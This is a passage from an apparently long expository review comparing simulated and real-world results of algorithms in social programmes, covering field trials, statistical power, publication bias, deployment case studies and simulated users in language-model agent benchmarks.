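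Even so, the squares were so small that little crime happened in them. The five comparison districts recorded 68 property crimes in these squares over the whole phase, so a 31% reduction would have prevented about 21. The trial also required the software to pick three squares in every district, even the quiet ones, and sometimes to pass over the best squares because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

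If the marked cars did reduce crime, the trial cannot show whether the cars or the predictions were responsible, because no group had a marked car patrolling places chosen by the previous method. Officers given the predictions but no dedicated car had no detectable effect on crime, which suggests that visible patrols mattered more.

### A risk score for child-protection workers

In child protection, a risk score seems to have improved outcomes. Grimon and Mills (2025) tested one in a randomised trial, reported in *Better Together?*, in a Colorado county where teams of social workers meet each morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each family and investigate about 30% of reports.

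A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation. The researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the team or hidden, and each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children over 17 months.

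Showing the scores reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval for the reduction from just above zero to 0.10 (p = 0.046). The evidence is not overwhelming, because the researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combined them, and the result is barely significant. Among children referred in the first year, who had more time to show an effect, the reduction was slightly larger, at 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.032).

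The hospital records were a demanding test of the score because the model had learned to predict foster care and its developers had no access to the hospital data. Foster care depends partly on officials' decisions and is only a proxy for harm to a child. An improvement in hospital outcomes suggests that the proxy was good enough for this use.

Workers with access to the scores investigated more of the children who later proved to be in danger, and fewer of those who were in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers used the score as a summary of the family's history, then judged for themselves whether an investigation would change anything. A child with a score of 20 might come from a family that child protection already knew well, while a new allegation about a child with a lower score might be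 more urgent.

The trial supports that account only indirectly. The teams' notes show that they discussed family structure and recent changes at home more. But workers might have made better decisions simply because the score saved them time looking up old records. The trial also had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, which would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills estimate that using the score alone would have done worse than workers with the score, but this comparison relies on modelling.

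### COVID tests at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in summer 2020 without enough COVID tests for everyone who arrived. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry between August and November.

Travellers filled in a form before arriving, with details such as their country, region, age and sex. Eva grouped similar travellers and estimated the share infected in each group from recent test results. It shrank the estimates for groups with few results towards the average, which is the correction for the optimiser's curse described earlier. Eva assigned most tests to the groups with the highest estimates, but reserved some for groups with little data, in case infection there was rising.

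Testing guided by Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many in the busiest weeks. Policies based on each country's published figures, such as cases or deaths per head, are a more demanding baseline, and governments commonly used them at the time. Eva's targeting found an estimated 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as those policies would have.

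Every border crossing used Eva, so these comparisons do not come from a randomised trial. The researchers calculated what the other policies would have found from real test results, including those from groups that Eva tested to gather information. The calculation therefore depends much less on assumptions about behaviour than a simulated network does.

Several features of the problem made Eva more likely to succeed. A test finds an infection only if the traveller is infected, so ranking travellers by risk is the same as ranking them by the effect of testing them. Unlike a school working with pupils, border staff did not have to persuade anyone to change. Results came back within days, which let Eva follow outbreaks that official figures showed later or not at all. Staff could carry out the plan by testing the people on a list.

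Greece also kept testing groups whose infection rates were uncertain, which kept Eva's data useful. The system that scheduled calls to mothers in India may have learned mainly about the people it had already chosen, a problem that Eva's design guarded against. The study did not use a comparison group to measure how many infections Eva prevented. The number of infections found is a close proxy, however, because Greece could isolate the people who tested positive.

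### Homelessness in Los Angeles and placing refugees

Los Angeles County uses a model to find people who may soon become homeless, then phones them to offer a caseworker and money. The model uses county records of events such as emergency hospital visits, arrests and food assistance. According to LAist, the model identifies people with about a one in four chance of losing their housing within 18 months. Los Angeles County (2025) reports that the average household receives $6,469.

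*Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) found that people who enrolled were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or meet a street outreach team within 18 months than similar people who did not enrol. The study compared 335 people who joined a pilot in 2022 and early 2023 with 1,285 eligible people who did not, according to Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study*.

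Enrolment was not randomised, and the people who answered the phone and accepted help may already have been in less trouble. If the programme had no effect and a quarter of all 1,620 people would have ended up in a shelter or in contact with outreach, the reported result would require a risk of about 8.5% among those who enrolled and 29% among the rest. That is a large difference for selection alone to create, but a smaller one could account for much of the apparent benefit.

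The programme's other headline figure, that 90% of people who complete it are still housed, needs a similar comparison. If one in four would have become homeless without help, as the model predicts, the other 75% would have stayed housed anyway.

A randomised trial is under way, with results expected in 2027. California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* describes it as a test of whether referral to the unit reduces homelessness, comparing people who are referred with similar people who are not. The trial should show whether the help works for people with high scores, but it will not show whether the model chose the right people. That would require also offering the same help to others, such as people at moderate risk or those who ask for it.

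Refugee placement comes closer to targeting by effect, because the algorithm compares the same person's prospects in different places. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues used past records from the United States and Switzerland to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location. They then assigned people to the places that suited them best, within each location's capacity, and estimated that this would raise employment by roughly 40% to 70% over existing practice.

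That advantage comes from a simulation, and the optimiser's curse may make the figure too high. If the algorithm sends refugees with similar skills to one city, they might also compete for the same jobs. Records of more scattered placements could not show this effect. To detect any such competition, a field trial would need to use the algorithm to place enough people in each city.

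## How much a field trial can detect, and how far its result travels

A trial that finds no significant difference between an algorithm and its baseline may have been too small to detect a real one. A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. When they assign whole villages to each method, power depends mainly on the number of villages rather than the number of people in them.

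### Counting villages instead of people

Suppose a trial assigns n villages to each of two seeding methods, and adoption varies between villages with a standard deviation of s. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of significance at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × s × √(2/n).

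If s is 10 percentage points, a trial with nine villages per method can detect a difference of about 13 points. Detecting a 3-point gain takes about 174 villages per method. With nine, the trial would miss a true 3-point gain nine times in ten. The estimated gain would have to exceed 9 points to be significant, so any significant estimate would be at least three times the true one.

Ten points may be too low for s. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (Chin, Eckles and Ugander, 2020) uses data from 150 Chinese villages where the share of households buying farm insurance had a standard deviation of 19.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 3-point gain would take about 660 villages per method.

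Recruiting more people in each village barely reduces the difference a trial can detect. If s is 10 points with 180 people per village, about half of whom adopt, adding an unlimited number of people would lower the detectable difference only from 13 points to about 12. The Honduran trial of vitamins and chlorine had 5,773 participants, but Chin and colleagues point out that its effective sample may have been as small as its 32 villages. With nine villages per method, the trial could reliably detect the 8.1-point lead it reported for vitamins only if villages varied by about 6 points or less.

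Researchers accept this drawback because people in the same village affect each other. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Kenya that gave about $400 to half the households in some villages. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours $188, and households in villages outside the programme $217. Comparing recipients with their neighbours would put the benefit at $47 a month, but comparing them with households in the other villages puts it at only $18.

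The same arithmetic shows what earlier studies could have detected. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 0.7 times the width of its interval. For odds ratios, the calculation uses logarithms.

| Comparison | Observed difference | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Central seeds against extension workers' choice in Malawi, year 3 | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
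| High-risk label against moderate-risk label in Wisconsin schools | 4.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Predictive maps against ordinary crime maps in Shreveport | 16 offences per district | about 150 offences |
| Decision-focused against two-stage training for calls in India | 379 engagement drops | about 710 drops |
| CHANGE against the most connected youth in Los Angeles | odds ratio 0.86 | odds ratio 0.60 |

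None of these differences was significant, and none was much more than half the size of the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. The results rule out some large effects, but they are consistent with both a useful gain and no gain.

### Learning about two seeding methods from the same village

Chin and colleagues found a way to learn more from each village by using its result as evidence about any method that might have picked its seeds. A simple comparison uses the result only for the method that did pick them. Their approach relies on the result depending only on who the seeds are, as it should, and random selection and friend nomination can easily pick the same people. Eight of the Honduran villages used friend nomination for one product and random selection for the other, and in three of them the random seeds were better connected.

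Suppose many villages have the same network as the seven people in the worked example, and each needs one seed. Researchers toss a coin to choose between random selection and friend nomination. Random selection picks each person with probability 1/7. Friend nomination picks Ella with probability 2/7, because she is the only friend Femi and Gus can name. A village that seeds Ella therefore gets twice as much weight in the average for friend nomination as in the average for random selection, whichever method picked her.

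| Seed | Chance under friend nomination | Chance under random selection | Weight for friend nomination | Weight for random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 29% | 14% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Ana or Ben (each) | 19% | 14% | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Carla or Dev (each) | 10% | 14% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Femi or Gus (each) | 7% | 14% | 0.67 | 1.33 |

In general, let a be the probability that friend nomination picks a village's seeds, b the probability that random selection does, and d the average of the two. If y is the village's outcome, the estimated advantage of friend nomination is the average over all villages of

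(a/d − b/d) × y.

Chin and colleagues prefer to rescale each set of weights to average 1. Because most villages count towards both averages, differences between villages largely cancel out. In this example, the estimate would be as precise as a simple comparison with about 16 times as many villages, if the choice of seed has little effect on the outcome. Real networks give smaller gains. With two seeds in each of the 150 Chinese villages, the new estimate would be as precise as a simple comparison of about 626 villages. The gain shrinks as the number of seeds grows, because the two methods become less likely to pick the same set of seeds.

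Researchers can also use the estimator to evaluate friend nomination with data from an experiment that chose seeds only at random. They cannot use it for an algorithm that always returns the same seeds, such as the greedy algorithm, unless the experiment could have picked exactly those seeds. The Malawi trial has a similar limitation, because it could have chosen at most four pairs of farmers in any village.

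### Farm insurance and school bullying

Chin and colleagues reanalysed two experiments that had chosen their seeds at random. In the first, researchers invited randomly chosen villagers in rural China to an intensive session about farm insurance, and about 45% of households bought the insurance on average. By reweighting the data, Chin and colleagues estimate that choosing villagers by friend nomination instead would have lowered this share by 4.4 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 8.5).

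That interval is probably too narrow. In 67 of the 150 villages, the actual seeds included someone whom nobody had named as a friend, so friend nomination could never have picked that set of seeds. Those villages have zero weight in the friend-nomination average, which is only as precise as an ordinary average of 28.5 villages. An exact test based on the random choice of seeds gives a p-value of 0.097.

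The second experiment invited 20 to 32 students in each of 28 New Jersey middle schools to take a public stand against conflict among their peers. The schools recorded an average of 0.15 conflicts per student, and friend nomination would have added an estimated 0.10. The standard formula gives a p-value below 0.0001, but the exact test gives 0.085. One school probably accounts for much of this disagreement, since its published weight implies it supplies about two-thirds of the friend-nomination average.

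These results are too weak to show that friend nomination does harm, but they do not support the simulations either. When Chin and colleagues simulated adoption on the same Chinese village networks, friend nomination generally did better than random selection. They suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including that well-connected people may be harder to persuade.

### When two policies treat most people alike

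Trials of weekly phone calls can assign people to arms individually, because a call to one mother should not affect another. But the difference between two calling policies is hard to detect, because both treat most people the same way. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, half of whom would do well without a call, and staff can call 30 in each arm. If each call under the better policy is 30 percentage points more likely to help, 9 more people do well on average. But chance also makes the number who do well differ between the arms, with a standard deviation of about 22. The trial would detect the improvement only about 7% of the time.

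Comparing only the people who received calls would remove most of this noise, but it would bias the result because the two policies call different kinds of people.

Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, instead look for people who could have swapped arms. Suppose Asha and Bina are in different arms, and neither received a call or would have received one in the other arm. If they had been assigned to each other's arms, staff would have called the same people, so the recorded outcomes are equally valid for that imaginary trial. The estimator averages over all such swaps. In effect, it gives Asha, Bina and everyone like them the same average outcome, so their good or bad luck no longer favours either policy. It does the same for people who received calls in the same weeks, if the other policy would also have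 called them in those weeks.

Mate and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and at least as precise as the simple comparison. In their simulations based on tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, one trial analysed this way was as precise as the average of 2 to 13 separate trials. When the policies made a single round of choices, one trial matched the average of 9 if they treated 3% of patients but only 2 if they treated 25%, because treating more patients left fewer people who could swap.

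They also reanalysed the first trial of calls to mothers in India and estimated that the algorithm's calls prevented 815 engagement drops, up from the original estimate of 622. A more precise method can move an estimate in either direction, so the increase does not show that the original figure was too low. The new figure is also relative to making no calls, not to calling mothers in rotation.

The method requires that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. It therefore cannot make up for a shortage of villages in a seeding trial, where the seeds are supposed to influence their neighbours.

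### Early sites that were better than later ones

Even a large trial may give a poor forecast for other places. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied the home energy reports that the company Opower produces for electricity utilities. The reports compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By early 2013, Opower and its partners had started 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households.

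The reports reduced electricity use by 1.7% on average at the first ten sites, which had 508,000 households, but by only 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott tried to predict the later results from the first ten sites, adjusting for household characteristics such as electric heating and house size. The predictions overestimated the reduction by 0.41 percentage points with one method of adjustment and 0.66 points with another. For a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

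The difference was much too large to be chance, so recruiting more households at the first ten sites would not have removed it. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to save, then expanded to others. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and saw smaller effects. It is sensible to start where a programme works best, but the early results then poorly predict its effect on other households and sites.

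Trials of algorithms could have the same problem if the organisations that agree to host them have better records or more capable staff than most. Delivery was far more complete in the Malawi trial than in HEALER's pilot, for example. The bias can also go the other way because, as Allcott notes, an innovative organisation may already run other effective programmes and have less to gain from a new one.

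Allcott found that Opower's trials at other sites still predicted a site's result better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

### Published nudges and government nudges

Publication adds another kind of selection. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, without a ban or a significant financial incentive. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with trials run by two American government units. The units shared the results of every trial they had run, so publication could not affect which of their trials were included.

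| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median smallest detectable effect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The published nudges look about six times as effective as those in the other group. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result was only a tenth as likely to be written up and published as one with. Without this selection, they estimate that the average effect in the journals would be 3.9 points instead of 8.7. By their estimates, publication bias accounts for about two-thirds of the 7.3-point gap between the two groups, with a range of 60% to 70% depending on the model.

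Most of the remaining 2.5 points comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academic nudges more often involved meeting people in person or redesigning the choice, while government units relied more on letters and emails. This split is uncertain because the 3.9-point estimate has a standard error of 1.9. In the 2020 working paper of the same name, DellaVigna and Linos put the corrected average at 3.2 points and concluded that publication bias could explain the whole difference.

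Publication bias inflates published effects more when trials are small. Suppose every nudge has a true effect of 3 points, and journals publish all the significant results but only a tenth of the others. If each trial can reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, like the median academic trial, the published results will average about 5 points. If each can reliably detect effects as small as 0.8 points, almost every trial will be significant and the published average will be 3. Consistent with this, the 2020 paper found that significant results were over-represented among the 16 government trials that became academic papers, but that this caused much less bias than in the academic sample.

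Expecting large effects may also lead researchers to run small trials. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the average effect in the government trials, the median forecast was 4 points among academics and 1.95 among practitioners.

*Scaling Nudges*, an analysis of 123 trials with more than 20 million people, identifies two further reasons why results differ. Nudges have less effect on people who would be unlikely to act without them, and their measured effect is smaller when researchers define the outcome broadly. For example, a pharmacy's reminder may bring in people who would otherwise have been vaccinated at another pharmacy. Counting vaccinations only at the pharmacy that sent it would overstate the reminder's effect.

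The same selection could affect the evidence on optimisation methods. An algorithm's developers often run its field trials too, and many of these trials could detect only large effects. Weak results are sometimes published, as in two of the trials of calls in India. But if they are published less often than strong ones, published field advantages will be too high on average, and the sim-to-field gaps calculated from them will be too small.

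## Case reports, interviews and counts of deployed systems

Few algorithms for social programmes reach a randomised trial. Evidence about the rest comes mainly from case reports, interviews with researchers and counts of published papers. These sources have no control group, so they cannot show how much an algorithm helped, and case reports cannot show how often deployments go wrong. But a good case report can identify the assumption that failed and who could have corrected it beforehand.

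### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. It aims to screen 60% of these patients each year for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, and the result can take ten weeks. Google built a system that could read an image in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

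Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses at 11 clinics used the system. It was designed to reject images too poor to read reliably, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses submitted. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

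The developers wrongly assumed that clinics would produce images like those in the tests. An earlier validation used 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme, all of them gradable, so its accuracy figures did not account for the ungradable images that later caused problems. If a system rejects a fifth of images and reads 95% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct result for only 76 in every 100. The nurses could have warned the developers about the clinics' lighting and internet connections.

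In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede reports that the team then stopped automatically referring patients whose images were ungradable. Instead, eye specialists reviewed each of these images alongside the patient's records.

The system remained accurate in the clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was right about whether patients had sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time and specialists 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The system detected 91.4% of cases and specialists detected 84.8%.

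None of this shows whether patients did better than under the old procedure, which also depended on nurses' photographs. Poor images are a problem elsewhere too. The medical news site MDedge describes an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics, where a trained photographer took them.

### School start times in Boston

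In December 2017, Boston's school district announced new start times for most of its schools. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, researchers at MIT, had written an algorithm to search for a timetable that would let teenagers start later, avoid sending young children home late in the day, and keep bus costs down. Under the new timetable, some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon, hours before many parents left work. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

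The search had apparently worked as intended, but a good overall score did not make the timetable acceptable to the families who were worse off under it. Those families had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing times, and could have told the district how a two-hour change would affect them. The district had surveyed families about the times they preferred, but their answers did not show how much harm a different time would do.

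The district did use the same team's algorithm for planning bus routes, which the researchers credit with saving about $5 million a year. New routes require much less adjustment from families than new school hours. Because the timetable never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have helped teenagers sleep longer.

### Lead pipes in Flint

After Flint, Michigan, changed its water source in 2014, lead from old pipes contaminated the drinking water. The city's records did not reliably show which homes had lead pipes, so crews had to dig to find out. Researchers led by Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz built a model that used property records and the results of earlier digs to predict where the dangerous pipes were, and it seems to have worked until the city stopped following it.

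Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in 2019 that about 70% of the homes where crews dug in 2017 had pipes that needed replacing. The figure fell to about 15% in 2018, after a new contractor took over and the city stopped using the model's predictions. Replacing 1,000 dangerous pipes takes about 1,400 digs at the first rate and 6,700 at the second.

The researchers had assumed that the city would keep digging where the model recommended. City officials were best placed to know that this was wrong, because they had to answer residents who asked why crews had skipped their homes. Those residents had little reason to trust official assurances about their water, so a dig that found a safe copper pipe was still useful to them, even though it counted as a failure in the hit rate.

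The fall from 70% to 15% probably overstates the model's contribution, because crews who start with the homes most likely to have dangerous pipes will find fewer as they work down the list, even if they follow it exactly. In 2019, a legal settlement with residents and campaign groups committed the city to using the model again.

### A drop in performance caused by missing labels

Sometimes the flaw is in the field measurement. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built for the organisation Insecurity Insight to find news reports of violence affecting humanitarian work. The organisation's staff check each article the classifier selects.

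The team first ran the new classifier alongside the old one for two weeks and found that, with the planned settings, staff would have to check 951 English articles a week instead of 46. The team chose a stricter setting that cut the number to 367, although it would find only about 41% of the relevant articles instead of 85%. Four months after release, 92% of the English articles that the classifier selected and staff checked were relevant, close to the 90% estimated beforehand.

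The classifier seemed to perform far worse on food-security articles in use than in testing. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of selected articles that are relevant with the share of relevant articles that are selected, fell from 0.679 to 0.014. Abilov and colleagues traced the drop to missing labels. Staff had unclear guidance and had not labelled food-security articles consistently. The classifier's true performance on this category is therefore unknown, and these two scores cannot be used to calculate the sim-to-field gap.

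### Why projects stall

Many projects stop before anyone uses the system. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why, drawing on interviews with 26 researchers about 33 projects and on five of the authors' own projects.

Universities reward publications, but deployment requires months of engineering that may not lead to a paper. One interviewee said that while a doctoral student does this work, their peers could be publishing three papers a year. Maintenance is even harder to justify, and it may stop when the student who built the system graduates.

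Partner organisations have their own constraints. A senior official welcomed a proposal to use AI against poaching, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. One team spent about six months working out what data its partner had, then learned that the partner had never collected what the project needed. Another team waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails. It then found a different hospital and applied for a grant within three months.

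A project can run out of money even when its system works. An interviewee from the HIV prevention project in Los Angeles said that a social work research team had supplied the labour from its own funding. Majumdar and colleagues list that project as deployed, so a partner cannot necessarily run a "deployed" system by itself.

These accounts identify plausible causes, but the study did not test whether the same problems were less common in projects that succeeded. Small budgets and staff turnover may affect nearly all projects. The accounts also came from published researchers, 21 of them based in the United States. Their partners might have blamed unsuitable proposals or researchers who left once they had a paper.

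### Where the 72% figure comes from

Majumdar and colleagues write that 72% of projects in this field never leave research and development, citing *AI for social good* (Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues, 2024), a report from the consultancy McKinsey. In that report, 72% is the share of experts, out of about 60 surveyed, who said that most efforts so far had focused on research and innovation rather than adoption and scaling.

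About 43 people gave this opinion about "most" projects. "Most" could mean that 55% or 95% of projects had this focus, so the survey does not measure the share that stall.

Majumdar and colleagues classify 23 of the 38 projects on their own list as deployed, whereas McKinsey's 72% failure rate would imply about 11. Their list cannot replace the McKinsey figure, though, because they deliberately recruited researchers who had published and had successful collaborations.

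The McKinsey report also says that 492 of about 600 use cases, or 82%, had at least one deployment. A use case is a type of problem, such as predicting leaks in water pipes. If 100 teams worked on leaks and only one deployed a system, that use case would still count as deployed. A later McKinsey article, *From job placement to disaster relief*, adds that most of these systems are still in early pilot phases.

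### Five field deployments in 112 papers

In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) reviewed 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on AI agents for social good, including both older multi-agent systems and newer ones built on language models. They classified 46 papers as conceptual, 33 as simulation only, 23 as small-scale tests, 5 as field deployments and 4 as covering various stages.

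| Source | What it counts | Share deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Bankhwal and colleagues | Types of problem with at least one deployment | 82% (492 of 600) |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Projects discussed by interviewees and authors | 61% (23 of 38) |
| Nemkova and colleagues | Papers reporting a field deployment | 4% (5 of 112) |

These percentages differ so much partly because they have different denominators. If every project produced four simulation papers and then one deployment paper, only 20% of papers would report a deployment, even though every project had deployed its system. Organisations may also deploy systems without publishing anything.

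The classifications are approximate too. Nemkova and colleagues worked from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed deployments reported only in the body of a paper. A person classified 50 of the papers and a language model classified the other 62. The model agreed with the person about deployment on 70% of those 50, although the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases among them.

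Papers from 2023 or later, which make up 71% of the total, reported a deployment or small-scale test about as often as older ones, at 25% compared with 28%. The newness of the field therefore does not seem to explain the low share. Although the exact share is uncertain, this literature contains much more evidence about proposals and simulations than about results in use.

### What reaches the published record

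Projects that stall are also the least likely to be published. Suppose 100 projects begin, 60 stop before launch, 25 succeed in the field and 15 fail there. If researchers publish field results for 15 of the successes and 3 of the failures, the published success rate will be 83%. The true rate is 63% among launched systems and 25% among all projects.

Of the two true rates, the first is more useful to a charity with a system ready to launch, and the second to a funder considering a new proposal. The second resembles an intention-to-treat analysis because it counts every project that began. Researchers normally calculate the sim-to-field gap only for systems that reached a trial, so it leaves out the loss when a promising simulation never leads to one.

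This selection differs from the publication bias in trials described earlier, because a stalled project has no trial result to suppress. Nemkova and colleagues found little systematic discussion of failures in the papers they reviewed. Abilov and colleagues report that only one of the 12 papers accepted for a 2021 conference theme on language technology for social good mentioned deployment. News coverage may have the opposite bias, since a timetable that angers a whole city is more newsworthy than a partner who stops answering emails.

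Selection also affects which methods researchers propose. One of Majumdar and colleagues' interviewees described adding unnecessary technical improvements so that a conference would accept a paper about fieldwork. If reviewers reward novelty, the literature will contain algorithms that are more elaborate than the field problems require, and fewer tests of simple rules that might work as well.

Later summaries can also overstate results. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that the Los Angeles project significantly reduced HIV risk behaviour compared with traditional methods. The reduction was significant only when compared with groups that had no peer leaders, not with groups whose peer leaders were chosen in the usual way.

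### Synthetic networks and language-model agents

Kong and colleagues propose using generative AI to make deployment easier. Part of the proposal addresses the shortage of network data, which forced the Los Angeles team to choose peer leaders from a partial map of friendships. A diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, would learn from existing networks and produce many artificial ones with similar patterns of friendship. Researchers could then look for a plan that works across all of them.

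Plans that do well on hundreds of varied synthetic networks could be more robust because they depend less on any one link. A single reconstructed network may contain mistaken links that a search would exploit. As with DOSIM's range of probabilities in the Los Angeles pilots, though, the protection would be weaker if the synthetic networks varied less than real ones.

The main objection to a network generator is that it adds assumptions without adding observations. Its users have to assume that the new community resembles those it was trained on. If the original data recorded Facebook friends who no longer spoke to each other, the synthetic networks would reproduce that mistake. Even perfect networks would not show whether people act after hearing from one contact or need to hear from two.

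Synthetic data can also make results look more certain than they are. Suppose an algorithm's advantage varies between real communities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and researchers have data from three of them. The average advantage has a standard error of about 5.8 points. Generating 1,000 synthetic networks from those three would make the simulated average very precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the next real community.

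The proposal would use language-model agents to translate staff instructions into mathematical objectives and constraints. For example, an official might ask for 20% more air marshals on flights to London during the Olympics. The agent would add this requirement to the scheduling problem, run simulations, and offer the official several plans to choose from. This could help when priorities change faster than programmers can update a system.

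Translating an instruction into numerical weights adds assumptions. "Give priority to mothers with little education" could mean counting their engagement twice as much as other mothers', or four times as much, and each choice would produce a different list of people to call. Showing staff several plans makes such choices easier to notice, but only for the people who are consulted. In Boston, an agent that took instructions from district officials might still have missed parents' objections.

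Kong and colleagues do not report a field result for the synthetic networks. Researchers could test them by surveying part of a new community, choosing one set of seeds with synthetic networks and another from the survey alone, and comparing both sets on a complete friendship map made afterwards. This would show whether the generator had filled in the missing friendships usefully, but only a field trial could show whether its seeds spread advice further.

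## AI systems: simulated users and test scores against studies with real people

Developers of language models mostly compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Benchmarks replace the people who will use the system with written questions or a second language model that plays the user. A few studies have also tested the same models with real people. Most found that the models did worse, though the size of the drop varied widely.

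A benchmark score usually has no baseline. If an agent succeeds in 80% of simulated conversations and 65% of real ones, the 15-point drop is not a sim-to-field gap, because a rival agent might drop by just as much.

### How a simulated user works

The benchmark τ-bench tests customer service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task has written instructions for a customer, for example one who wants to return an air purifier. A language model receives these instructions and plays the customer. The agent being tested sees only the conversation, the company's policies and a database, which it can change using software tools. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final version. In some tasks it also checks that the agent gave the customer the information they asked for. The agent scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

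Developers also train agents on simulated conversations, rewarding behaviour that scores well. This makes a simulator's faults more harmful, because training can adapt an agent to them, just as control policies adapt to errors in a physics simulator. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated user may reveal information too early, invent facts or end the conversation too soon. These faults give the agent a different task from the intended one, even if its score does not change. *UserProxyBench* tests whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they behave like people.

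### Simulated customers against 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 Americans to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent, always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

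The simulated customers were easier to serve than the real ones. In the air purifier task, the person typed only a name and postcode, failed the identity check, and then was unsure which order to return. The conversation took eight turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. The table compares GPT-4o with people across all the tasks.

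| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The 14-point lead is the largest and is not typical. Zhou and colleagues also grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute difference between simulated and human success rates across the groups. By this measure, GPT-4o was off by 9.6 percentage points and GPT-5.1 by 17.2. But separate batches of people, compared in the same way, also differed from each other by 8.1 points. Much of GPT-4o's apparent error could therefore be ordinary variation between small samples.

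Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. Four models trained by other researchers to imitate users or human conversation all produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not reliably help. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of its messages with polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

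The comparison with people is also limited because the volunteers were acting out someone else's problem. A real customer would probably know more about their own order and care more about the result. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out careless conversations, which may have removed some behaviour that real customers show.

### When the grader is also a model

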